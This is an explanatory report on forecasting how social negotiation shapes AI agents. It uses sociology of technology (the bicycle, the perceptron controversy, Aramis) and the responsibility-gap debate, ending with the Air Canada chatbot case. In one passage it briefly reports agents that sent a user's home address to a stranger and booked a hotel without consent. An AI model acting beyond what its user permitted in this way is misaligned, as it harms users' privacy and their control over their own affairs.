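# Forecasting how social processes will shape the design of advanced AI systems

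## What does it mean to forecast how society will shape AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software or machines without a person directing each step. Companies now sell agents that shop, write software and deal with customers, but the design of these products is far from settled. Forecasting how society will shape them means predicting which designs engineers, buyers, regulators, users and critics will negotiate, and what people will take the agents to be. Sociologists and historians of technology have developed the idea that such bargaining partly determines a machine's form, but they have mostly applied it to machines that already exist.

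AI agents differ, for example, in whether they ask the user before spending money. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, records that at the end of 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent needed the user's approval at checkout. Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity, went ahead by itself once the user had started it. Capability does not obviously explain the difference, since almost all of the 30 agents ran on models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini), and their makers therefore had much the same technology to work with.

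That comparison is loose because the two products also differ in other ways. Payment systems provide a closer one. Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, lets an agent pay without seeing the user's card details. According to Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, a person had to approve every spending request when Link launched this feature, but Stripe already planned to let people set limits and choose when an agent could act without further approval. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* describes a wallet that supports both designs: users can approve each purchase, or approve a budget and leave the rest to the agent. Stripe reports that Meta's agent Muse pays through the same wallet and asks the user to approve the total every time.

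Companies also change their minds about how much approval an agent should need. In 2025 Google promised that its checkout agent would "always ask for your permission first" (Srinivasan, *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*). Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) instead describes an agent that buys when it finds a match for the brands, products and spending limit the user has set. Newsroom America reported that by November 2026 Google was giving its Gemini assistant a task mode that completes purchases under spending caps. These sources don't establish that Google has dropped the final confirmation before a purchase, and in July 2026 its personal agent, Spark, still needed approval for sensitive actions (Sood, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*).

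Improvements in the models partly explain why companies gave agents more freedom. OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, once spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a newspaper columnist, as AARP recalls in its guide to the newer product, and customers will want to approve purchases if an agent makes mistakes like that. But even if an agent shopped flawlessly, someone would have to bear the loss when a customer disowned an order. Mastercard gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong underwear, asks whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the customer should pay, and says it is working out the answer with a coalition of partners. Fortune (2026) describes one part of such an answer, in which the agent's provider signs a digital record that links the user's account, the agent and the task, and turns the original request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce. Companies have to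 agree on such arrangements, however good the models become.

Users' habits also affect how much autonomy agents get. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default makes the user approve each action. Newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still monitoring it. Anthropic concludes that people grant agents less latitude than the models can handle. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Still, it is hard to see how changes in the models alone could explain a difference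 between new and experienced users of the same product.

### What counts as an agent, and what agents do

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define an agent as software that can make plans to suit its context in an environment that is not fully predictable. They complain that vendors use the word for everything from a single prompt and reply to a customer-support system that works through many steps. Staufer and colleagues required four properties: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct action on an environment, and enough generality to cope with vague instructions. In practice, a system had to make at least three tool calls by itself and be able to change things on a computer.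 The definition at the head of this section is close to theirs, but it includes specialised agents, which they left out. The choice of definition matters for forecasting because, if vendors may call any chatbot an agent, a forecast that "most firms will use agents" could come true just because vendors relabel their existing products.

Autonomy comes in degrees. Staufer and colleagues borrow a scale that grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. On that scale, the dispute over spending is about whether the customer should be an approver or an observer. Mitchell and colleagues grade systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code. They argue that nobody should build systems at the highest level,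 because the risks to people grow as people give up control.

In late 2026, agents buy gifts, watch inboxes for delivery notices, write to shippers about late packages, and search for bargains in the background for weeks, according to NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). Gemini's task mode also phones businesses in all but five US states, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026). Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public API at the start of the year. Agents on business platforms are another large group. On several of these platforms, an incoming email or a changed database entry starts the agent, and no person is involved until it has finished. NPR also mentions users whose agents sent a home address to a stranger or booked a hotel without consent.

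### Three things to forecast

The first kind of forecast concerns design choices, meaning what the makers build in, leave out or set as the default. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) use the title's term for the choices that matter most with agents, which are what people may delegate, with what authority and oversight, and how control returns to them. They observe that developers now bury these decisions in prompts and settings. One might forecast that by the end of 2028, at least three of the five most used shopping agents in the United States will, by default, complete a purchase of under $50 without asking the user to confirm it. Anyone could check this by opening an account with each agent and placing a small order. A forecast of capability would cover whether the agents can make the purchase correctly, but not whether they ask first by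 default. Researchers have already checked design choices on a larger scale. The Index records 45 facts about each agent, and *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) catalogues design patterns in 22 agent systems.

Stabilisation is the process by which one design and one meaning come to be taken for granted. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to outside tools, may be stabilising. Staufer and colleagues found it in 20 of their 30 agents, and found a protocol that lets agents talk to one another in six. But companies often promoted their own connectors over the open ones, which suggests that the choice of format was not yet settled. One could forecast that a survey using the same criteria in 2028 will find MCP in at least 25 of 30 agents, and no rival format for connecting tools in more than five. The outcome depends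 on how many firms respond to one another, so no test of a single model could reveal it. A forecaster might also be right that one format will win by 2028 but wrong about which.

Forecasts can also concern social meaning, or what people take an agent to be. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a web page for somebody, so the rules that websites post for automated crawlers do not bind them. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent. A year later, Amazon is blocking Meta's Muse and gives much the same reason, NPR reports. The two sides could agree on every technical fact about an agent's visit to a store and still disagree about whether to treat it as a customer or a bot, so measuring capabilities would not settle the dispute. One checkable forecast is that, by the end of 2028, most of the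 ten largest American online retailers will admit a customer's agent under their published terms without separate permission. Terms of service are only one proxy for social meaning, and others, such as court rulings and opinion surveys, might support different conclusions.

Capability still limits which designs are workable. In a Visa test that NPR also reports, AI models failed in 42% of runs to recommend a product that met the customer's needs. A firm that releases an AI shopper with that error rate has a strong reason to keep the confirmation screen. As error rates fall, more designs become tolerable. A forecast of which ones people will adopt depends on what the forecaster thinks drives technology in general.

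### Does technology follow a logic of its own?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely dictates social change. The strong form holds that each invention leads to the next, engineers follow that sequence, and the rest of society adapts. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2014) discusses the business ethicist Richard De George's complaint about a popular version of this belief: "What technology can do and can be developed will be done and developed." For a strong determinist, forecasting the design of agents is easy in principle, because models will do a task such as shopping unattended roughly when they become able to.

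The weak form of determinism is harder to dismiss. It holds that technology makes some arrangements more attractive than others and that people generally respond accordingly, though they could do otherwise. A confirmation screen takes the user a few seconds and loses the seller some sales, so a weak determinist would expect such screens to gradually disappear unless a law, a liability rule or a strong custom keeps them in place. The political scientist Allan Dafoe attributes this pressure to competition.

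Constructivists start from the people involved. In their account, engineers, funders, regulators, manufacturers, the media and the public each push for a design that serves their own interests, and the negotiations end when they coalesce around a particular design and a particular meaning for it. Johnson takes this account from science and technology studies, the academic field that studies how scientists and engineers work. Feasibility matters, but it also depends on people, since nothing becomes feasible unless researchers keep working on it and someone keeps paying them. The outcome is contingent, meaning that it could have been different. Johnson considers it an oversimplification to tell the story afterwards as a straight line from the first prototype to the product in the shops, though such a story can always be told. Many constructivists would add path dependence, meaning that later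 outcomes depend on the order of earlier, sometimes accidental, events.

### Prediction, speculation and vision

Johnson distinguishes between predictions, speculations and visions of the future of agents. A prediction is a claim that time will show to be true or false. A speculation is more tentative and open to alternatives, and its author does not offer it for testing. A vision is a picture of a future world that motivates people to bring it about because they think it desirable, inevitable, or both. Visions attract money and researchers even when they are fanciful, and Johnson warns that they draw attention away from other things people might build.

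The categories overlap in practice. Visa writes that consumers will need to experience reliable shopping with a human in the loop before they move to "fully autonomous agentic commerce". On its face, this is a useful prediction about which of two designs will come first, but much of it is vision. It gives no date and no measure of "reliable", so it would be hard to prove wrong. Visa also assumes that shopping is heading toward full autonomy, and it has an interest in carrying the payments.

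This report will also need scenarios and conditional forecasts. A scenario describes a possible future, not necessarily the most likely one, to explore its consequences. A scenario in which every large retailer bars outside agents and runs its own could be informative even if it is improbable. A conditional forecast has the form "if X, then probably Y". For example, if card companies make the agent's provider pay for purchases that customers disown, then most providers will probably keep asking for approval above some small sum. Such a forecast can be tested only if X happens, but it separates knowledge of a social process from guesses about events. Suppose a forecaster gives Y an 80% chance if X happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't, and gives X a 50% chance. The overall chance of Y is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55%. That figure is close to even odds and hides the forecaster's definite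 view of how liability affects design.

Johnson concludes that prediction is especially hard because so many actors shape a technology, and nobody can be sure which of them will have the most influence. In 2014, Johnson could not say whether people would ever use self-driving cars, or what the cars would be like if they did, because developers still had to persuade regulators and the public, and the effort to persuade them would change the design.

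Even if outcomes are contingent, the process that produces them may be regular enough to help forecast them. Johnson's account describes a fairly regular process, in which interested parties negotiate over rival designs and eventually agree on a technology's form and meaning. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker built a theory from such steps, the social construction of technology (SCOT). If these steps recur from one technology to the next, an observer could look for them while a technology is still unsettled. With shopping agents, the observer could have listed the retailers, card companies, banks and customers, and asked what each would object to. They could have expected some large shop to object to visitors it could not identify, without foreseeing Amazon's quarrel with Meta in particular. This is easy to write after the quarrel, and constructivists themselves warn against tidy stories told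 in hindsight. Forecasters have to show that knowing the process narrows down the outcome while the outcome is still open.

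## How do sociologists explain why a technology takes the form it does?

SCOT grew out of the sociology of science, where David Bloor had argued for the symmetry principle, the rule that scholars should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, illustrate it with X-rays and N-rays, a form of radiation that a French physicist reported in 1903 but that does not exist. Under the rule, a scholar cannot explain the acceptance of X-rays by saying they are real, then explain some physicists' acceptance of N-rays by vanity or patriotism. Pinch and Bijker applied the rule to machines. A historian cannot say that the modern bicycle won because it worked better, since people at the time disagreed about what a bicycle should be good at.

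### The bicycle

In the 1870s the usual bicycle was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel meant more speed, and the rider sat high above the road. The people who bought high-wheelers were not waiting for something better, so Pinch and Bijker rejected today's view of the machine as a clumsy forerunner of the safety bicycle, the low, chain-driven design that most people still ride.

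The analysis starts with relevant social groups, meaning people who share an interpretation of a technology and so see the same problems in it. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, cite a history of cycling in which the first buyers were lively young men with money, among them clerks and schoolmasters. Labourers could not afford a bicycle. Long skirts and Victorian ideas of decency kept most women from riding, and older men feared a fall over the handlebars. Some people had no wish to ride and wanted the authorities to ban bicycles.

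The next step is to list the problems that each group saw. Women needed a machine they could ride in a skirt, and older men needed one that would not throw them. For the young men, the danger was part of the attraction. In Rosen's retelling of the case in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the same bicycle was macho to one group and dangerous to the others. This is interpretive flexibility, in which different groups see different things in the same technology and several designs remain open. Manufacturers responded to these different views by selling tricycles, high-wheelers with the small wheel in front, high-wheelers with a somewhat lower seat and, from 1879, a low bicycle with a chain to the rear wheel.

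The air tyre shows how such a dispute can end. John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration, which was a nuisance on low-wheeled bicycles. Sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. Many people thought the tyre ugly, and some complained about its grip. Then riders on air tyres began to win races, and sporting cyclists wanted the tyre for its speed. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem, because the cyclists accepted the tyre as the answer to a different problem from the one it was introduced to solve.

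Closure can also be rhetorical, meaning that a group comes to believe a problem is gone, whether or not anyone has solved it. Pinch and Bijker's example is an advertisement that promised near-total safety to riders of the Facile, one of the lower high-wheeled bicycles. If enough nervous buyers believed it, demand for safer designs would fall even if the Facile still threw its riders.

Stabilisation took much longer than any single dispute. Rosen reports that it took nineteen years for people to take for granted that a bicycle had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

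Bijker later added the concept of a technological frame, meaning the goals, key problems, theories, rules of thumb, tests and exemplary machines that members of a group share. It resembles what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm in science. According to Klein and Kleinman, Bijker thought a frame keeps people from considering some designs and makes the remaining ones easy to pursue. The frame also helps explain why the air tyre succeeded. Sporting cyclists tested bicycles by racing them, so a few races could persuade them to accept the tyre when years of argument about comfort could not.

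An observer in 1885 could have used this kind of analysis to predict some of the bicycle's development. The usual high-wheeled bicycle excluded women and older men, many of whom had money to spend, so manufacturers would probably keep trying low designs. The observer could also have predicted that sporting cyclists would drop their objections to any feature that won races. But they could hardly have predicted the air tyre, which Dunlop had yet to introduce, and would have been even less likely to guess that a tyre designed to reduce vibration would make bicycles faster.

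### How neural networks lost an argument and later won it

A dispute among AI researchers went through the same steps, but its closure did not last. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the connections between simplified neurons. Other researchers favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit symbols and rules for handling them. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with many of the people involved. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how the field's accepted account of the dispute developed.

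Rosenblatt and his colleagues saw the simple perceptron as a first step towards a model of the brain. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT saw its popularity as a problem. An Oklahoma newspaper had announced a "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", and Rosenblatt's admirers wanted money for bigger machines. Minsky told Olazaran that these projects did not seem to be making progress. Papert later admitted that he and Minsky were partly trying to stop the waste of funds and research effort. They spent several years on a mathematical study of what the machines could not do, and published it in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

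The simplest of these limits takes a few lines to prove. A perceptron's output unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose two inputs have weights *a* and *b*, the threshold is *t*, and the unit should switch on when exactly one input is on.

- With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* is at least 0.
- With one input on, the unit must switch on, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*.
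- With both on, the sum is *a* + *b*, which is greater than 2*t* and therefore greater than *t*. The unit switches on when it should stay off.

No choice of weights avoids the contradiction, but adding one unit between the inputs and the output does. Suppose *a* and *b* are 1, *t* is 0.5, and the extra unit switches on only when both inputs are on, subtracting 2 from the sum. The four possible sums are then 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required.

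Minsky and Papert proved similar results for larger machines with a single layer of adjustable connections. Such a perceptron needed at least one unit that took input from every point on a grid to tell whether the number of lit points was odd or even, which defeated the purpose of combining many small, local observations. It needed units that took input from many hundreds of points to tell whether a figure on a 100-by-100 grid was in one piece. An ordinary computer could do both tasks with a short program.

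People disagreed about what the proofs meant. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so a model of human perception need not do so either. Bernard Widrow, who led a neural network group at Stanford, thought the results largely irrelevant because his group was already working with more complicated networks. Minsky and Papert wrote little about networks with several layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks was "sterile", and added that somebody might yet discover a good way to train them.

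In Olazaran's account, the controversy closed because hardly anyone was left to answer the book. Widrow had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. The neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money in 1966 and switched to robotics within symbolic AI. Rosenblatt continued with little support. A former ONR official recalled that the office could spend about $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, whereas ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could spend hundreds of thousands or millions, and ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. By then many researchers believed that Minsky and Papert had refuted neural networks in general, though the proofs covered only the simplest kind.

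Symbolic AI gained most from this belief. In 1976 two of its leaders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, counted the absence of specific rival theories as evidence for their own. Olazaran also argues that symbolic AI's rise into an established, legitimate approach with its own funding and hierarchy produced the official history, in which *Perceptrons* had shown that researchers must abandon neural networks.

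The controversy reopened in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented back-propagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connections accordingly. Paul Werbos had developed a similar method in the 1970s, but met resistance when he proposed it for neural networks. Conditions were better by 1986 because computers had become much cheaper, parallel computing was attracting interest, and symbolic AI was having trouble with speech and pattern recognition. The large models that run today's agents are neural networks with many layers.

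The participants' accounts of *Perceptrons* changed too. In 1981 Minsky said that it had stopped papers on the subject, and in 1988 he reportedly regretted its chilling effect. Papert complained that other AI researchers had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad. His *One AI or Many?* presents the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences. In a later interview Minsky still insisted that the limits applied to networks with many layers, and called the contrary belief a false rumour.

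Olazaran goes too far in arguing that technical superiority resulted from the closure and so cannot have caused it. In 1969 Rosenblatt's side had no satisfactory way to train networks with several layers, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. Neither difficulty depended on who won the argument. Social causes better explain how a proof about one kind of network came to count against all of them, and why so few people in American AI spent the 1970s looking for a training method. A careful forecaster in 1969 could have read Minsky and Papert's own caveat and concluded that the closure would hold only as long as nobody found such a method.

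### Systems and networks

While Pinch and Bijker followed one machine and the groups around it, the historian Thomas Hughes studied entire systems. *Networks of Power* (1983) is his study of electricity in the United States, Germany and Britain between 1880 and 1930. He counts utilities, banks, engineering schools and laws as parts of the system, along with generators and cables. Hughes found that these systems grew unevenly, and he called a part that had fallen behind and was holding up the rest a reverse salient. Olazaran explains that the term comes from military history, where it means a section of an advancing front that lags behind. Engineers usually have no trouble finding a reverse salient. The creative step is to restate it as a critical problem, meaning one that somebody can solve.

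Thomas Edison's first power stations supplied low-voltage direct current, and the cost of copper made it uneconomic to send that current much more than a mile. Edison's engineers could only ease this problem. Rivals solved it with alternating current, which became a competing system. Hughes generalized that when people cannot correct a reverse salient within a system, a new system may emerge. Olazaran applies the idea to neural networks, where the reverse salient was the training of several layers. Minsky and Papert drew more attention to that problem.

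Hughes also argued that systems acquire momentum. As a system grows, more people have money, skills or careers tied up in it, and they push it to continue in the same direction. Social choices therefore shape a young system more easily than a mature one, which can look as if it followed a logic of its own. This puts Hughes between the constructivists and the determinists. Economists have formal models of a related effect, lock-in.

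A forecaster who follows Hughes would look for the part of a system that is delaying the rest, and for signs that money and engineers are moving towards it. For shopping agents, proof that a customer authorised a purchase is a plausible candidate, because many payment companies are working on it. To judge momentum, the forecaster could count the long-term contracts, trained staff and regulations that depend on a particular design.

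The French sociologist Bruno Latour helped develop a different approach, actor-network theory. Its practitioners describe a technology as a network of allies that somebody has to recruit and hold together. They count objects such as motors and microchips as allies, along with people such as ministers and engineers. The network weakens if a motor overheats or a minister loses interest.

Latour's best-known study of a technology, *Aramis, or the Love of Technology*, is about a failure. Aramis was an automated transit system that the Paris transport authority and the engineering company Matra developed from about 1970 to 1987. Small cars were to travel close together like a train, without any physical coupling, and then split off to take passengers directly to their destinations. In the book, a fictional sociologist and a young engineer investigate who killed the project and find no culprit.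 Successive governments, the company and the transport authority had all supported Aramis, but for different reasons, and its basic concept hardly changed in seventeen years while the politics and the proposed routes did. Latour blames its backers for treating the design as finished when they should have kept renegotiating it. Matra also built VAL, a simpler driverless metro whose backers did compromise on the design, and it opened in Lille in 1983.

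Aramis suggests that a project is in danger if its backers agree on its name but want different things from it, and in more danger if the specification stays the same when the backers change. An outsider can check for both by comparing what the backers say with successive versions of the design. Enthusiasm is a poor guide to a project's prospects, since the Aramis project had plenty of it for years before it failed.

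### Power, absent groups and consequences

Stewart Russell, an early critic of SCOT, argued in 1986 that an explanation must cover both what groups think about an artefact and "what they are able to do about it" (quoted in Klein and Kleinman). If two groups dislike a design equally, the one that owns the factory can do more to change it. Pinch and Bijker's reply, in the same issue of the journal, mostly defended their relativist method. Ten years later, Pinch conceded that critics who raised the issue of power "have a point", but attributed the gap to the early studies' focus on design rather than to an inherent limitation of the approach.

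The political theorist Langdon Winner broadened the criticism in his 1993 essay *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He complained that constructivists studied the groups that took part in a dispute but ignored people who were affected but had no say, as well as options that nobody proposed. He also argued that they explained how a technology arose but said little about what it then did to people's lives, and that they declined to judge whether the technology or its effects were good.

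In a 1996 study of cars in rural America, Pinch and the historian Ronald Kline partly answer the complaint about consequences by following the technology past its sale to what users did with it. Some country people at first hated the car and called it the devil wagon, but farmers later adapted cars as mobile power sources. Kline and Pinch also show how the idea that men were the technical experts kept women out of this work. But they explain the failure of the anti-car movement partly by saying that the car's advantages became "all too clear cut". Klein and Kleinman find this odd in a field whose scholars insist that things are rarely clear-cut. The explanation is also close to the kind that the symmetry principle forbids.

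Winner's point about absent groups matters more for forecasting. Bijker finds relevant groups by interviewing a few participants, asking them who else matters, and continuing until the list stops growing. Klein and Kleinman object that this will miss anyone the participants have excluded or never noticed. They compare two versions of the bicycle story to show how much the explanation depends on the search for groups. The original article explains the design mainly by differences in what riders wanted, while Bijker's 1995 book gives manufacturers a larger role and adds Parliament and advertising. Bijker advised researchers to use their judgement about which groups to include, but this does little to help them include a group they don't know about.

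Bijker's own history of the fluorescent lamp clearly shows the role of power. Of the two possible designs, a high-efficiency lamp would have cut customers' electricity use, while a high-intensity lamp would have kept them buying both bulbs and electricity. Lamp manufacturers and electricity companies settled on the high-intensity lamp. Bijker notes in passing that nobody informed the public, and that the manufacturers knew they could not promote any new lighting without the electricity companies. Klein and Kleinman think these asides contain most of the explanation. Two concentrated industries, one dependent on the other, controlled the discussions and chose a lamp that "worked" for both of them, while millions of scattered customers took no part.

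Klein and Kleinman therefore propose to start from structure, by which they mean the formal and informal rules that give some groups more resources and opportunities than others. They make several general claims about who will prevail:

- Organised producers will usually have more influence on a design than retail customers, whose main power is to refuse to buy.
- A government agency that is the only buyer of a machine can largely dictate its form, but loses that power as the maker finds other customers.
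- Where employers, workers and the state are all well organised, they will probably negotiate the design of new industrial machinery. Where workers are scattered, employers will probably decide it.
- Rules of access affect closure. Klein and Kleinman cite research on American weapons procurement, in which so many groups can demand changes that designs keep growing and rarely settle.

Klein and Kleinman add that groups are better able to shape a technology when they have money, political influence, or a way to link their design to something people already take for granted. They offer these claims as a programme for research and illustrate them mostly with cases whose outcomes they already knew, so the claims still need testing.

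### What would the models rule out?

Pinch and Bijker already knew which bicycle had won when they looked for the groups that had shaped it, so it is hard to tell which outcomes their theory, the social construction of technology (SCOT), rules out. If the high-wheeler had survived, a sociologist could have written that sporting men were the group that mattered and that manufacturers had persuaded everyone else not to fear it. If high and low bicycles had both lasted, the explanation could have been that interpretive flexibility had persisted, meaning that different groups still understood the bicycle differently. If SCOT fits every outcome equally well, it gives a forecaster no reason to expect one over another.

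The perceptron case shows how an explanation based on power can become circular, and how to avoid this. Olazaran says Rosenblatt failed to fend off Minsky and Papert's attack because he "was not powerful enough". This is circular if the only evidence of his weakness is that he lost. But Olazaran also has evidence that does not depend on the outcome. In 1966 an observer could have counted the active neural network groups, found out who funded them, and compared that funding with ARPA's spending on symbolic AI. Those figures would have shown that a quick victory for neural networks was very unlikely. The observer could not have told from them whether somebody would later find a training method, and the eventual outcome depended heavily on that.

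Hughes's claim about reverse salients rules out little by itself, because it fits whether people correct the weak part, build a rival system or put up with it. It becomes a forecast when somebody names the weak part and gives a date. The idea of momentum rules out more, since it implies that a mature system should not change direction quickly without a large shock. Actor-network theory in general rules out almost nothing, because an analyst can always look back and find an ally who left. The narrower lesson of Aramis rules out a project thriving for long with a frozen design and changing backers, but it comes from one project, which Latour chose because it had failed.

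Bijker writes in *Do not despair* (1990) that theory had been a concern in social studies of technology from the beginning, but he did not promise predictions. Klein and Kleinman quote the advice that researchers should treat the SCOT concepts as "sensitizing concepts", or aids to noticing things, rather than follow them like a computer program. Bijker later wanted to study technology and society as a seamless web in which each shapes the other, which makes forecasting harder. Klein and Kleinman reply that nobody can then separate causes from effects. A forecaster has to separate them, at least provisionally, in order to infer something unknown from something known now.

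Klein and Kleinman's claims come closest to meeting that need, because one can usually see in advance which groups are organised and which are scattered. Their view of producers and customers implies that card companies, large retailers and the makers of shopping agents will mostly get the approval rules they want, even where most customers would prefer different ones. Researchers could test this prediction by surveying customers' preferences now, recording what each company asks for, and checking the agents' default settings in a few years.

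## Did sociologists foresee who would answer for what AI agents do?

In the 2000s Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow argued that machines able to learn would cause harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible, a problem that became known as the responsibility gap. Deborah Johnson replied, drawing on the constructivist sociology of technology, that such a gap would arise only if people chose to allow it. Her forecast can now be checked, because a tribunal and several legislatures have since had to decide who answers for what AI systems do.

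### The gap that Matthias and Sparrow expected

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. While a machine works as its manual describes, the operator can predict what it will do and is responsible for the results. If it does something the manual does not allow for, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

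Learning machines upset this division. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns from the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait. The mistake isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because the lift learns by making mistakes.

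Matthias argues that programmers have lost more control with each advance in their methods. A programmer who writes every line can find an error and correct it, but nobody can read what a neural network has learned as they would read code. Tests also reveal less about a network that keeps learning after it is sold, and a software agent acts where its maker can't see it. Matthias thinks human supervisors would not solve the problem, because people want these machines for work where experts are unavailable or too slow. Giving up the machines is, for Matthias, "not a realistic option". The argument covers both moral and legal responsibility.

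Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Blaming the programmers seems unfair if they warned the army of this risk, and they cannot control a machine that learns from experience. Officers already answer for artillery shells that go astray, but shells do not choose their targets, and the more the aircraft really chooses its own, the less fair it is to blame the commander who sent it. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not mature enough to be blamed. He concludes that armies should not use the weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death.

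Both arguments are about fairness. Sparrow accepts that an army could still punish the commander, but objects that this might be unjust, so a court that makes a company pay for its agent's mistake does not refute him. Matthias also claimed that traditional ways of assigning responsibility could not cover such cases, and that claim is easier to test.

### Johnson's reply

Johnson starts from the constructivist premise that many groups negotiate over a technology and could settle on different designs. In 2014 she could point to a US Department of Defense report suggesting that military robots would develop less towards autonomy and more towards supporting human decisions. Some robotics researchers also wanted machines that worked with people. Fully autonomous agents were therefore only one possible direction, though competition may leave less room for choice than this implies.

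Johnson then separates two decisions that Matthias and Sparrow treat as one. If people release machines that nobody can fully understand or control, they still have to decide whether to accept that nobody answers for what the machines do. Johnson cites critics of Matthias who point out that the law already makes people answer for things they could not control. Under strict liability, for example, a defendant owes compensation even if they were not careless.

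The last premise is about what responsibility is. Johnson takes the relevant kind to be accountability, a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences if the explanation is poor. Laws, professional codes, job descriptions and custom establish who owes what to whom. After an accident, investigators ask whether the design was adequate, whether the parts met their specifications, whether the instructions were clear and whether the user followed them. The machine's design affects the answers but doesn't determine who has to give them. Johnson concludes that whether a gap arises "depends on human choices not technological complexity".

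Johnson and Noorman, in *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2014), turn this argument into advice. They want engineers and others to think of an agent as a system of people and devices, to specify what "autonomous" means in each case, and to work out early who will be responsible for what. Early decisions matter because a design can make some ways of assigning responsibility difficult later. A built-in recorder in a self-driving car, for instance, makes it easier to establish who is responsible for a crash. Ethicists call this early work anticipatory ethics, a method for influencing the future. Most of the paper is recommendation, including its starting point that people "are and always should be" responsible for machines.

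### Which of these claims could have been wrong?

Johnson admits that "we do not and cannot know what future technologies will be like". She also allows that people may one day accept a responsibility gap. Her main conclusion is that if they do, the cause will be their own choices, and it is hard to imagine an event that would prove this false. But she and Noorman also made claims that events could contradict:

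- Existing systems of liability, insurance and public criticism will make sure that people take responsibility for their machines. Johnson wrote this in Reason's *Don't Fear the Robots! Human Responsibility Will Keep Them in Check*. It would have been wrong if courts had begun to accept a machine's autonomy as an excuse.
- New technologies often require some extension of existing law, and agents would not be unusual in this respect. This would have been wrong if judges had found that the old rules simply did not apply to AI.
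- People will understand in general how agents work, even though they will not be able to control them directly or fully predict what they will do in a given situation. This would be wrong if even the makers could give no general account of how their agents worked.
- Designers can make agents transparent and keep them well within human control. This would be wrong if nobody could build a useful agent of that kind.

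The claim about liability is the most useful forecast because it specifies both an outcome and the institutions that will produce it. But it gives no date or country, so a critic could not say when it had failed.

### What the tribunal and the legislators did

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page of the website, where the policy excluded applications made after the journey. Air Canada refused the refund. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

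The case is known for the argument that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote those words in his ruling to describe what Air Canada's position amounted to, though legislative staff in California, relying on a news report, later attributed them to the airline. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website.

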